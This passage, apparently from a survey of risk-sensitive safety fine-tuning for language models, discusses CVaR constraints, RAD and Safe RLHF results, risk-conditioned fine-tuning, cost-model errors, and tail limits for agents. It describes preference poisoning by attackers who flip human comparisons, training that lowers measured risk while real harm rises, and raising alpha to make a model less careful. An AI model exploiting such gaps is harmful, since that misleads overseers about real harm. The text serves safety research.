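The constraint guarantees that risk falls by at least $\kappa$ if $W_\phi$ is zero, but it does not require $W_\phi$ to be zero. Suppose 5% of the reference model's responses cost 50, another 5% cost 100, and the rest cost nothing. In the new model, those costs are 10 and 200. With CVaR weights at $\alpha = 0.1$, the improvement is $0.5 \times 40 = 20$, so the new model satisfies the constraint with $\kappa = 10$. But the worsening is $0.5 \times 100 = 50$, so CVaR rises from 75 to 105.

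Training does little to prevent this directly. RAD estimates the quantiles from sampled responses and smooths the constraint with a method from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest transport cost. The resulting gradient gives a response a bonus for each improved quantile that its cost does not exceed. Apart from the effect of smoothing, a response whose cost is above all the improved quantiles gets no bonus, whether that cost is 20 or 200. The estimator also leaves out a factor that is largest where costs are sparse, usually in the tail.

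Chittepu and colleagues state the condition and expect $W_\phi$ to approach zero as training converges. A designer who wants the guarantee could require $I_\phi - W_\phi \geq \kappa$. With CVaR weights, this is a CVaR limit of $d = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mathrm{ref}) - \kappa$, which the methods in earlier sections can handle. RAD's limit is relative to the reference, so if the reference has a CVaR of 75, a reduction of 10 still leaves 65.

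### RAD on a 3-billion-parameter model

The experiments started from a reference model, Qwen2.5-3B fine-tuned to follow instructions. RAD had to improve on this reference by $\kappa = 10$. Because the reference had a mean cost of about 0, Safe RLHF had a limit of −10 on mean cost. The CVaR and VaR versions used $\alpha = 0.1$. The exponential version gives steadily more weight to worse quantiles, and the uniform version weights them all equally. Each result is the average of three training runs.

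| Model | Safe responses, by cost model | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | Ties | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 55% | | | |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | | | |
| RAD, uniform | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |

By the cost model's scores, the CVaR version had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF and a slightly higher mean cost. A tail constraint should have this effect, and the result suggests that the failure in the example above did not occur in these runs.

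The gain from 93% to 97% is less certain than it looks because the same cost model was used for both training and evaluation. The algorithms also differed in more than the constraint, since only Safe RLHF trained a critic. Comparing RAD's CVaR and uniform versions avoids the second problem. They differ by five percentage points, but the uniform version's results had a standard deviation of five points across runs.

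HarmBench is a more independent test because its adversarial prompts were not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. The CVaR version won 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 24.9%, with standard deviations of 7.8 and 6.6 points, so the two were about even. The exponential version did better. Pairwise verdicts don't measure how harmful the losing response was, so they cannot show whether the worst responses improved.

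The CVaR version gained safety but lost helpfulness. Judged by reward model scores, its responses won less often than Safe RLHF's, while the exponential and uniform versions were about level with Safe RLHF. Since refusing more often usually lowers cost, a fair comparison would tune both methods to the same helpfulness and then measure the tails of their cost distributions. The present evidence favors the exponential weighting, which produced 96% safe responses with no clear loss of helpfulness.

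### One model for several risk levels

A medical assistant may need a smaller $\alpha$ than a tool for writing fiction. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so an operator can change $\alpha$ without retraining. Their objective averages the per-prompt CVaR over prompts and over randomly drawn values of $\alpha$.

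The method uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, with a small network that predicts the threshold from the prompt and $\alpha$. The language model samples several responses to each prompt, and the update penalises those that score worse than the threshold. At $\alpha = 0.1$, only one response in ten comes from the tail on average, so it helps to train the threshold network across prompts. Because the score combines reward with the KL penalty, a response can enter the tail for diverging from the reference model as well as for being harmful.

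To make the model respond to the risk level $\alpha$, Liu and colleagues add five sets of adjustments to some of its attention parameters, and a small network that converts $\alpha$ into a mixture of the five. This increases the parameter count by 1% for Pythia-70M, the 70-million-parameter model used in the main experiments. Writing the risk level into the prompt worked less well, even after training.

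They trained at $\alpha$ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the levels in between. The table gives the average score of the lowest-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of responses on a harmfulness task, where higher scores are safer.

| Model | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 0.4$ | $\alpha = 0.6$ | $\alpha = 0.8$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues' method, trained at 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
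| Same method, trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Same method, a separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The single conditioned model scores very close to the separately trained ones. But so does the model trained only at $\alpha = 0.1$, and the differences are smaller than the standard deviations of about 0.2. On this task an operator could always use the most cautious model and score almost as well, probably because the test measures only harm, not helpfulness. An adjustable $\alpha$ is useful when caution makes a model worse in some other way. On film reviews, the conditioned model scored 0.90 at $\alpha = 0.8$ and the model trained at 0.1 scored 0.79, although the standard deviations were 0.20 or more.

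Liu and colleagues also used a separate language model to judge the responses. It rated the conditioned model slightly below the separately trained ones on the harmfulness task and clearly above the model that only had the risk level in its prompt. They also ran experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters but did no human evaluation.

As in Chaudhary and colleagues' method, $\alpha$ determines which responses count but does not limit their cost. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing $\alpha$ for a given use remains an open problem. They also warn that someone could raise $\alpha$ to make a model less careful, and recommend that operators restrict its range.

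### When the cost model is wrong

All these methods control the tail of a learned score, which may differ from the tail of real harm. Suppose 1% of responses have a true cost of 100, the rest have a true cost of 0, and the cost model scores every response 0. The estimated mean is then too low by 1, and the estimated CVaR is too low by 10 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and by 100 at $\alpha = 0.01$. In general, an average error of $e$ in the scores can shift the mean by at most $e$, but CVaR by up to $e/\alpha$.

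Errors of this size are realistic. Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on data from all three rounds, and it classified 85.8% of test responses correctly as safe or unsafe and ranked 70.4% of pairs correctly. The annotators agreed with each other on 66.5% of safety comparisons. If a cost model mislabels 14% of responses, the 10% with the highest predicted cost could in principle all be safe responses mislabeled as unsafe.

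Missed harms are worse than false alarms for a method that trains on the tail. A harmful response with a low harm score never enters the tail, so no update discourages it. If it also earns a high reward, training makes it more common. Further training can then lower the measured CVaR while real harm rises.

Training a cost model on pairwise comparisons creates another difficulty for the pooled tail. Each comparison involves two responses to the same prompt, so adding 50 to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The pooled tail compares scores across prompts, so those 50 points could put harmless responses into it. Dai and colleagues' safe and unsafe labels reduce the problem by tying each score to a common zero. HC-RLHF trains its cost model without these labels, and RAD also describes a plain comparison loss. A network will tend to score similar prompts consistently, but the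 loss does not require it. The per-prompt objective avoids the problem because adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt does not change which of them are worst.

Some errors are deliberate. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an attacker who can reverse up to $F$ human comparisons over $K$ episodes. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which it has little other information, since a false label does most damage there. When the transition probabilities are known, its total regret is at most of order

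$$\frac{m}{s}\left(\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{F}{\alpha}\right),$$

ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. Here $m$ is the number of features that determine the reward, and $s$ is a lower bound on how sharply preferences respond to differences in reward. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the first term, the ordinary cost of learning, by about 3. It multiplies the second, the damage from false labels, by 10.

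Under four kinds of attack, the algorithm had lower regret than a version without the weights. Its theoretical guarantee requires reward to be a linear function of known features, so it does not extend to a language model. The guarantee's dependence on $\alpha$ is still a useful warning, because the factor $1/\alpha$ comes from CVaR itself. A designer who chooses a smaller $\alpha$ needs a more accurate cost model and has fewer examples of severe harm to train it on.

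Human checks can reveal such errors if they include responses that the cost model rated as safe. Liu and colleagues suggest asking people to score several responses to each prompt and averaging the worst scores. At $\alpha = 0.1$ this takes at least ten human scores per prompt.

### Agents that take many steps

Language models increasingly work as agents that run code, send messages or change files over many steps. A limit on single responses can be far too loose for these agents. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, about 18% of tasks with 200 actions will include at least one harmful action.

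None of the language-model experiments above tests a tail limit on such tasks, so limiting the CVaR of a whole task's cost is still a proposal for language-model agents. Dai and colleagues' method covers single-turn conversations, and they leave longer ones to future work. The other methods also train and test on single responses.

The methods used for robots suggest a way to apply tail limits to language models. An episode would be a whole task, and its cost would be the total harm from all the model's actions. A language model can usually read the transcript of its earlier steps, so it has some of the memory that a tail limit requires. The transcript doesn't normally contain the cost so far, but the designer could add the remaining budget to the prompt, as a simple form of state augmentation. The designer could also measure some costs, such as deleted files or unauthorised payments, from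 logs instead of estimating them with a learned model. The hardest part would probably be collecting enough bad episodes, because a single task can take hours and most tasks cause no harm.
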